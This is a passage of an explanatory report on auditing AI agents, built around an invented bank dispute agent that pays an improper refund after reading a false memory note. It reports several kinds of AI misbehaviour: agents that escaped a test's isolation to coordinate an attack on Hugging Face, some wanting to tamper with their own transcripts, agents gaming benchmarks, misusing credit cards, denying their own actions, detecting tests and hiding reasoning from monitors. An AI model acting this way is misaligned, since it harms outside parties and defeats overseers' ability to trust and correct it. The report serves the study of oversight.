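In a harder test, the researchers removed every agent's name, and the method's attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. If the measure simply counted correct answers, random guessing among four to six agents would score 17% to 25%. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests the measure is stricter, but the result is hard to interpret. The method wouldn't help with the refund, since a payment contains no prose and a five-word note is probably too short to carry a reliable signal.

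Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a real system. There is good evidence that an agent can keep protected records with little overhead, but nobody has shown that auditors reach better verdicts with those records.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose an *Auditability Card*, a short form on which developers state what evidence their agent leaves. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about missing logs. The table gives their sample answers for Aegis and invented ones for the dispute agent.

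| Question | Aegis | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with inputs, outputs, time and decision | Tool calls and memory lookups, with the text |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation | Start, lookups, calls and end; no memory edits between runs |
| Which rules can a machine check? | Rules set by the user | The $200 limit, but not whether staff approved an exception |
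| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate executor and session; the rest only partly | Customer, agent and tool; author run for each note |
| What protects the record? | Level 3 | Level 2, with the latest hash stored at another company |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | No recovery |

A buyer could use such a card to compare agents before choosing one. The bank would have learned from an honest answer to the first question whether its system recorded memory lookups. But a developer fills in the card in advance, as with a model card, so the auditor still has to check that the records exist for the run in question.

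### Tracing a note from one run to another

Unlike a chronological log, a *provenance graph* shows which data went into which decision, because it links every output to the inputs and steps it came from. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) builds one for agents by extending PROV, a web standard for describing data, the activities that use or produce it, and the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions.

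Developers add one line of code to each tool and put a wrapper around the model. The software then records each tool's inputs and outputs, each prompt and response, and the model's name and settings, and links them automatically.

The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a simulation scores the possible next moves and an agent built on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers. With the graph, an engineer can start from a bad decision and work backward to the prompt and sensor data, or forward to everything the decision affected.

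In the refund case, the backward path goes from the payment to the model call, then to note 118, run 3071 and the earlier customer's letter. The forward path goes from note 118 to every run that retrieved it and every payment in those runs. An auditor checking a single payment needs only the backward path, but the bank needs the forward path to find other improper refunds.

Both paths depend on the bank storing each note as a separate item. If it stores only the finished prompt, the graph will link the payment to a long block of text rather than to individual notes. A link also shows only that the agent had the note, not that the note changed the decision. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing system, but did not measure how complete the graphs were or how much overhead the recording added.

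### Connecting a run to the bank's decisions

To conclude that note 118 was false, the auditor had to know that the bank's limit was $200 on February 9. Neither run's record contains that fact. It belongs in an *audit trail* of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose, which covers a model's whole life cycle, from the choice of training data to evaluation, deployment, monitoring and repairs.

The trail's main addition is a record of human decisions. When someone approves a release, waives a rule or vouches for a licence, the trail records who did so, why, the scope of the decision and any conditions, in the same chain as the technical events. For the dispute agent, an auditor could look up who approved a payment function with no cap. If the bank also logged every change to its refund policy, the lack of an entry for February would support the claim that nobody had raised the limit.

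Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would identify the version, prompt and approvals in force that day, but the bank would still have to examine other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice. Nian and colleagues make the related criticism that the trail records training and deployment events but leaves out tool calls, retries and delegation.

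The trail also stores little text from live use. By default, the published program can keep only a hash of each request and response. An auditor who already has a copy of the note could use the hash to confirm that the copy is authentic, but nobody can read the note from its hash. The program is a demonstration, and Ojewale and colleagues have not tested whether it helps investigators work better.

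### Publishing whole runs

A bank's validation file usually summarizes its test runs, for example as "no serious errors in 2,000 disputes". *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) argues that researchers should publish the runs themselves, which it calls *rollouts*. A rollout card contains the full record, the rule that turned the record into a score, and a *drops manifest*, which lists everything the score left out.

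Suppose the bank had started 2,050 test runs and 50 of them had crashed. Its summary would be accurate for the 2,000 that finished, but the failure rate would be 2.4% if the crashes counted as failures. The drops manifest would list the 50 missing runs, so a reader could decide how to count them.

Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They also graded the same stored results from older models in different ways, so any change in score came from the grading. On τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% if passing meant beating the median entrant and 13.3% if it meant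 winning a gold medal.

Full records also let people answer questions that the original testers didn't think of. One benchmark had labelled 4,855 agent responses as safe based on their text. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls in the same records and found a forbidden call in 1,002 of those responses (20.6%). In nearly all of these cases, the agent had visibly refused the request. Auditors also have to answer questions that nobody anticipated when the records were made. For example, nobody knew in February that note 118 would matter in April.

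A bank can't publish its customers' letters, but the format allows redacted or restricted records if the card states what is missing and why. A bank can still choose a flattering score, but a reader with access to the record can calculate a different one.

### How long to keep a record

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a standard period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They recommend longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use someone's accounts. They would put only redacted logs in an incident report and give investigators the rest on request. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it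 stored nothing.

The disputed payment came 64 days after the agent wrote the note. Under a 30-day limit on keeping records, the bank would have deleted the record of run 3071 by April, along with the letter that explained the $500, before any investigation into the payment began. The bank should therefore keep the record of a run for at least as long as any note from that run stays in memory. Since the dispute agent's notes never expire, this would mean keeping some customers' letters forever. The bank could avoid that by deleting old notes, or by saving with each note only the sentence it came from.

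## What a run record can and cannot prove

The auditor of the $450 refund can use the eight entries for run 5526 to establish what the dispute agent read and what it paid. An audit report usually has to establish more. The auditor may want to claim that the record contains everything that mattered, that the false note caused the payment, that the bank can reproduce the run, and that an outsider can check all of this. Each claim needs evidence beyond the entries.

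### "This is everything that mattered"

If the latest hash is stored elsewhere, an intact hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. It can't show that the software wrote every entry it should have. If the harness never recorded memory lookups, the chain would still verify, but any note the agent retrieved from memory would be missing from the record.

Solozobov built DEMM-Bench to measure how badly an auditor would go wrong by accepting a record because it exists. It contains 64 invented cases, each about one decision by an agent, and covers eight types of record, including provenance graphs, signed delegation chains and the logs of a tool firewall. For each case, a scorer has to judge whether the record can answer the questions an auditor might ask:

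- Who acted, and on whose authority?
- What did the agent ask to do, and what actually happened?
- Which policy applied, and what was the basis for the decision?
- Which data and tools did the agent touch?
- Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use?
- How well can anyone verify the answers?

Eight cases are complete. In the other 56, Solozobov removed or corrupted something, in seven ways, then applied simple rules for accepting a record. The table shows which of three rules gave the correct verdict.

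| What is wrong with the record | Accept if a trace exists | Accept if a signed or hash-chained entry exists | Accept if the format is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| No evidence of authority | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| No policy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conflicting identities | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Missing links between steps | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
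| No model, prompt or tool versions | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Only the final action remains | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Only after-the-fact documents remain | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

Accepting any record with a trace, or any with a valid format, gave the wrong verdict in 48 of the 64 cases (75%). Accepting any record with a signed or hash-chained entry gave the wrong verdict in 32 (50%). Each error was to accept an insufficient record.

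These percentages are a poor guide to real records, because seven-eighths of the cases are faulty by design. If 10% of a bank's records had such faults, in the same proportions, the trace rule would wrongly accept about 8.6% of all its records. Within each row of the table, each rule also got either all eight cases right or all eight wrong, so the 64 cases contain hardly more information than the eight rows. Solozobov says that the benchmark doesn't estimate how common such gaps are in practice. The pattern in the table is more useful than the percentages. It shows that a signed entry for the $450 payment would pass as evidence even if nothing in the record identified the bank's policy.

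Two stricter rules made no errors. One required four kinds of document together, and the other ran a check designed for each type of record. Solozobov's scoring method also accepted no insufficient records, but it classified individual answers correctly only 56% of the time, and 25% of the time on the question of what the agent asked to do and what happened. Software may therefore be able to reject an insufficient record without reliably identifying what is missing from it.

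*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade securities and lists ten kinds of evidence a reviewer needs. None of the surveyed studies recorded all ten. The list includes records from outside the agent's control. In the paper's invented example, the agent's records show a holding of 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

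A second, independent record is also the best way to test whether the first is complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had been running agents through a hacking test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. Many of them found a shared message board that one agent had improvised, and several hundred used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on the contents of the board and on transcripts of about 1,300 runs. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because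 most had small gaps. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to the contrary, so a record can be incomplete even when nothing has been redacted from it.

The bank could copy this method by drawing 100 payments from its payment ledger and looking for each one in the run records. If it found all 100, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of payments lacked a record. The test wouldn't detect missing notes, since notes don't appear in the payment ledger. To find those, the bank would have to compare the run records with a separate log of reads from the memory store.

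### "This is why it acted"

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Suppose the reasoning in run 5526 reads "the customer's evidence is convincing and the amount is within the limit." An auditor might conclude that the agent acted because of the evidence and never ask where the limit came from.

Written reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's output because each new word depends on the whole context, including the note. The reasoning becomes part of that context and influences what follows, but the note can also make a payment more likely directly, even when the reasoning mentions only the customer's evidence.

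In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often models' written reasoning left out something that had influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint in the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are long out of date. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also from 2025, argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, but that it missed some misbehaviour and might stop working as development methods changed.

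There are now signs that the run record is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, calls a system *monitorable* to the degree that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems might become harder to audit and investigate. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

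One of those properties is the need to write things down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to refund $450 is surely easier than that, so a current model could probably do it without writing down any reasons. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

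Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In the Hugging Face case, METR used it to establish that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, often openly. Such an admission is good evidence, but its absence is weak evidence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation lowest on a scale modelled on audit evidence, below logs, reruns, inspection of the model's internals and confirmation from outside parties.

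Rerunning the decision without the suspected input gives stronger evidence. For the refund, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the context as it stood just before the note entered it.
2. Let the model continue from there 50 times with the note, using the stored transaction record and a dummy payment function.
3. Do the same 50 times with a harmless note of the same length in its place.
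4. Compare how often the agent requests the $450.

Suppose the agent makes the payment in 45 of the runs with the note and in one of the runs without it. By the earlier formula for failures that depend on an input, at least 98% of these payments depended on the note. Allowing for chance in samples this small, a cautious figure would be nearer 85%.

If the auditor removes the note only before the last step, its influence may remain because the agent's own earlier text may still mention $500. If the customer's letter had also claimed a $500 limit, removing the note alone might change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the note had no effect. To catch this, the auditor can remove each input separately and then both together. This becomes hard when the influence is spread over a long text, as it was when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 sentences and the model's answers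 still shifted.

Without such a test, an auditor can easily blame something the agent read that did not change what it did. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fed fake news to trading agents. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. An auditor who blamed every fake item that reached a decision would have been wrong about six times in ten. In another study that Ren and colleagues cite, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs by teams of agents, but found the decisive step in only 14.2%.

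### "We can reproduce it"

The removal test requires the bank to run the model again, and the same input won't always produce the same output, partly because of server load.

In 2025, Thinking Machines measured the effect of server load by asking one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice turned off. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests in a batch no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

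A bank that runs the model on its own servers could repeat a run exactly, though more slowly, if it also stored any random numbers used in the run. A bank that rents the model can't control how requests are batched, and the vendor may have updated the model since the run. The data that the agent's tools return also changes. If the auditor looks up the disputed transaction in June, the search will return a charge that the bank has already refunded.

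"Replay" can mean three different things, and an auditor should find out which of them a vendor is offering.

| Kind of replay | Does the model run again? | Do the tools run again? | What it can establish about the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing back stored replies and results | No | No | Whether the harness, given that request, would pay, and whether a new rule would have stopped it |
| Regenerating the model's replies from stored tool results | Yes | No | How often the model requests $450 in that context |
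| Regenerating everything in a test copy | Yes | Yes | Whether today's agent still makes the error |

Playback can be exact because it doesn't call the model. Solozobov points to products from Styra and Permit.io that already rerun past permission decisions against changed rules. The bank could test a year of refund requests against a proposed $200 cap and count how many the cap would have stopped. Playback can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as making three $150 requests instead.

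Regenerating the model's replies works only while the model makes the same requests as before. If it now requests the merchant's record, which the original run never looked up, there is no stored result to return. Yagubyan found that most runs that diverge do so within their first two steps, so this is likely to happen early. Changing the prompt or model makes it even more likely. Solozobov cites a May 2026 preprint that calls this the "Replay Divergence Problem".

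A single rerun that fails to reproduce the payment doesn't discredit the record. The auditor needs enough reruns to estimate how often the agent makes the payment, and few people collect them. Of the ten kinds of evidence that Ren and colleagues list, studies recorded reruns on identical inputs least often.

Sometimes nobody can rerun the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted afterwards. According to OpenAI, even its own researchers couldn't use it. METR could read what the agents had received and written, but it couldn't remove a message and rerun the model to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

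The model may recognise that a rerun is a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognise tests, and a model that does may give the answers its evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test, so a model might recognise a replayed dispute if the letter is from April but the date given is in June. Using real stored results in the rerun should help prevent such inconsistencies.

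Comparing runs with and without the note gives some protection, because the model is equally likely to suspect a test in both. The protection is weaker if a model that suspects a test also distrusts its notes, because the note would then appear to matter less than it did in April. Searching the rerun's transcript for remarks about testing can't rule out suspicion, because a model can be able to tell tests from real use without ever mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both this ability and models' tendency to make the distinction.

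### "Someone can check it"

An auditor can read the record of the refund in a few minutes. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working through the records.

Investigators needed the messages to explain why hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, because OpenAI's instructions had told each agent to solve its task only by one specified method. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent had sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four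 hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Like the false note in the dispute agent's case, the messages worked as instructions even though nobody had approved them.

Several things stayed uncertain even with this much data:

- A large share of the runs ended at the same moment on July 12, and METR doesn't know why.
- Some agents also communicated in places that the data didn't cover.
- By July 19, agents had gained enough access to make editing the board feasible, and OpenAI copied it a day later. METR thought significant tampering unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
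- The faked commands in some transcripts were obvious tests, but a more skilful fake might have escaped METR's notice.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident,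 so METR was partly using a model to investigate copies of itself. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

AI-assisted log reading can still reveal behavior that scores don't show. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The researchers used a language model to help inspect the logs and found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and agents that had misused credit cards while booking flights. An answer copied from a published benchmark can earn the same score as one the agent worked out. Log reading also works better when the reader knows what to look for, as an auditor checking a single payment does.

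Privacy law limits how much a bank can record and keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a bank may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Customers can often have their data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. A bank would have trouble justifying recording every letter and keeping it forever.

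Erasure also conflicts with tamper protection, because deleting a letter from a hash chain breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the letter separately and putting only its hash in the chain. Once the bank deletes the letter, the chain still verifies, but the auditor can no longer read what the agent read. A very short text may still be recoverable from its hash, because anyone can hash likely wordings and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this if the bank deletes the number along with the text. But nobody can then confirm that a surviving copy is authentic.

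Redaction is less drastic, but it can remove the evidence. A filter that blanked out all sums of money would turn the false note into "refund limit raised to", which would no longer explain the refund. For this refund, the bank could keep the note, the sentence it came from and the policy in force at the time, and delete the rest of both customers' letters.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold records. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in.

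The August investigation was also narrower than METR thinks such work should be. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR then wants them to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The August investigation didn't cover these last two steps. METR accepts that the full process could take weeks or months.

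A standing arrangement would remove the need to negotiate access after each incident. GovAI's research paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that developers give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have to internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access.

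METR set out its own terms the same month. The developer may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that there were redactions and whether important findings depend on the redacted material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

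A bank has fewer trade secrets in its refund records and could let an outside auditor read them on its premises, but it might not be able to repeat a run for the auditor. If it rents the model, only the vendor can supply the version that ran in April, so the bank would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep each version available for as long as the bank keeps that version's run records.

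## What regulators and supervisors ask to see

Run records and old model versions cost money to keep, so many banks will keep only what their regulators ask for. A regulator can ask for evidence about a model, the whole system built around it, or individual actions. An auditor needs evidence about that specific action to explain the $450 refund, and few rules on AI require a bank to keep it.

### US guidance on models

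The agencies jointly issued their April 2026 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC published with Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC, the guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and any rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Generative and agentic AI are also outside the guidance's scope.

Both exclusions affect the dispute agent, because its language model is generative AI and its payment function is rule-based software. The payment function would probably stay outside the guidance even if the agencies brought generative AI back in. The missing $200 cap was a fault in that function, so an examiner who kept strictly to this guidance would have no reason to look at the part of the system that failed.

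A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, even for an ordinary credit-scoring model. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, the 2011 version had led banks to spend heavily on regular validation and documentation, and had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for small banks.

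Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, says banks that already run agents are in a "gap year" in which they have to set their own rules. The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information, which lets banks and others comment before the agencies decide what to do. The request would cover model risk management in general and generative and agentic AI in particular. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as a plan, but said it was a sign that formal guidance was coming. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had separately called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

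Bank examiners have started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination, both in writing and in person. They ask about riskier uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. So far their questions have mainly been fact-finding, and they have not told banks to adopt particular practices. A bank may therefore have to describe its dispute agent to an examiner without an official list of what to include.

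Litigants might also ask for records. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker. The starting number was presumably small, so the percentage may make the growth sound more dramatic than it was. Still, a bank that has deleted its run records will have trouble defending a disputed decision in court, even if its supervisor accepts the deletion.

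### Canada and the UK

Canadian and British supervisors kept AI within the scope of their guidance on models. Guideline E-23, from Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The guideline covers a model's whole life, from design and review through deployment and monitoring to retirement. Institutions are also supposed to keep an inventory of the models that carry more than a negligible risk.

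The UK's SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has been in effect since May 2024. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Under the statement's definition, a model's inputs and outputs can be qualitative, so a program that reads a letter and writes a reply can count as a model. The US definition fits such a program badly because it refers to "quantitative estimates".

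The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the guidance to complex rule-based software that has a material effect on business decisions. The dispute agent's harness might well qualify, and a reviewer examining it would have a good chance of noticing that the payment function had no cap. SS1/23 covers a narrower range of firms than the Canadian guideline, because it applies only to those with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models.

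Both documents set out a supervisor's expectations rather than law, but the supervisor would probably follow up with a bank that ignored them. That gives them more force than the current US guidance, though the evidence they call for is still mostly about models. A Canadian bank would have to review a dispute agent, approve it for a stated use and monitor it. Good monitoring could reveal a rise in refunds above $200. But neither document specifies that a bank should store what an agent read before each payment, so a bank could satisfy its supervisor and still be unable to find note 118.

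### Model cards in US government purchasing

The US government relies on model cards most directly when it buys AI. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued memo M-26-04. It implements an executive order under which agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Before buying one, an agency has to obtain:

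- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- materials that help people use the product
- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency that needs more detail can ask about the model's training, its test results, the controls available to customers, and any changes made by a reseller. Those changes may go beyond the model itself, since a reseller may have added its own prompt or filters.

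This is a reasonable use of a model card because the buyer is deciding whether to acquire the model. But the memo wouldn't help much with the refund, because it concerns political bias and accuracy in what a model writes, and an agent can be neutral and still pay $450 instead of $200.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order issued that autumn, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even basic customer-service chatbots and does not imply that a system surpasses humans.

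The framework has sixteen components and mostly covers systems. The OCC writes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Examiners can therefore classify a use of AI by what could go wrong, how much the bank has delegated to the software and how closely people supervise it. By this standard, the dispute agent deserves attention because it can make payments, even if its model is simple.

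Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's components. The table shows the four most relevant to this subject. The last column contains suggestions for the dispute agent that are not part of the framework.

| Component | What examiners may consider | What it could mean for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Some principles of model risk management still help, but a bank may adapt how much it checks, how often and how independently, depending on the consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary and whether a vendor keeps updating it | Retest when the notes have changed, as well as when the model has |
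| Performance monitoring | Measures and thresholds may cover average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm, with some observation in real time | Raise an alarm at the first payment above $200 |
| Testing | The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is | Include disputes in which the agent reads old notes |
| Documentation and auditability | One of four components that provide evidence that controls continue to work, along with testing, vendor risk and internal audit | Show that the payment cap was on during run 5526 |

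Of the framework's components, monitoring differs most clearly from older practice. Back-testing treats a single error as noise, but an examiner who follows the framework can ask how the bank would notice one rare, costly action.

An examiner checking the documentation could be satisfied with evidence that the payment cap was on, without asking why the agent requested $450. That is sensible for a supervisor, who mainly wants to know whether the bank can contain its agents.

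Data governance, another of the sixteen components, bears most directly on the false note. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may consider both the data it gives a system and the new data from prompts, outputs and logs. Governance of this data may cover its quality, its origin, who can see it and how long the bank keeps it. Note 118 counts as new data because the model produced it.

The purpose component resembles the harness specification that Gertler and colleagues propose. Before launch and after each material change, a bank may record what the agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person should step in.

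The OCC states that its framework does not establish expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks need not use it to assess themselves. The OCC still expects every bank activity to be safe, sound and lawful, whatever technology is involved, and an examiner could object on those grounds to an agent that pays out money without a working limit. Banks will probably prepare for the questions in the framework anyway, since their examiners will have read it.

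State examiners have a similar playbook. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small, so this playbook may matter more to most banks than the OCC's framework.

### Singapore's framework for agents

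Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body for digital industries, and applies to agents in any field. Organisations can follow it voluntarily. It has four parts:

1. Assess the risks before launch and limit what the agent can do, for example by restricting its tools and data.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, and decide which actions need a person's approval.
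3. Use technical controls, tests and monitoring throughout the agent's life.
4. Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

The advice on testing suits agents better than a conventional validation exercise does. Under it, testers check whether the agent completes the whole task, follows policy and calls its tools correctly. An agent that quotes the $200 limit and then pays $450 would pass a test of its text but fail a test of its tool calls. Huyut's experiment, in which agents sometimes denied what they had just done, suggests that testing the tool calls matters.

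### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties concerning models, systems and individual events. The model duties apply to developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task and include the large language models that banks buy. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document how they trained and tested a model and give the EU's AI Office that documentation on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The required information is roughly a model card required by law, although much of it can stay confidential.

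The duties about systems and events apply only to high-risk uses, and the dispute agent's current use probably isn't one. However, the Act lists assessing whether customers are creditworthy as high-risk. If the bank also let the agent do that, and had developed the agent itself, it would have the duties of both a provider and a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

#### Technical documentation

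Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its design and architecture, any ready-made models in it, its human oversight, its known limits, and dated, signed test reports. The provider must also describe changes it determined in advance and changes it made later.

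This comes much closer to describing the whole agent than a model card does. A provider that described the architecture properly would have to mention that the agent keeps notes and reads them in later runs. But a list of changes "made by the provider" doesn't obviously include notes the agent wrote. If the bank interpreted the phrase narrowly, its documentation could be complete without mentioning note 118.

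#### Automatic logs

Article 12 comes closest to requiring a run record. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to capture events that are relevant for three purposes:

- recognising situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after launch
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

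The Act doesn't say whether a prompt, a memory lookup or a tool call is such an event. The argument for including memory is fairly strong, because a note that replaces the refund limit can change how the system works. The bank therefore needs the note's text to recognise a possible substantial modification.

A provider could reply that the Act is more specific where it requires inputs to be recorded. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Because the Act has no such list for other systems, a provider could infer that logging the time and outcome of each credit assessment is enough. The first reading fits the stated purposes better, but until regulators or courts settle the question, two careful companies could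 keep very different logs.

For now, providers have to decide for themselves which events are relevant to log. A technical standard may settle some of this. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard, describes what an AI system should be able to log and how to structure the information. If the EU adopts a standard for this purpose and publishes a reference to it in its official journal, companies that follow the standard can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirement.

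#### How long companies must keep the evidence

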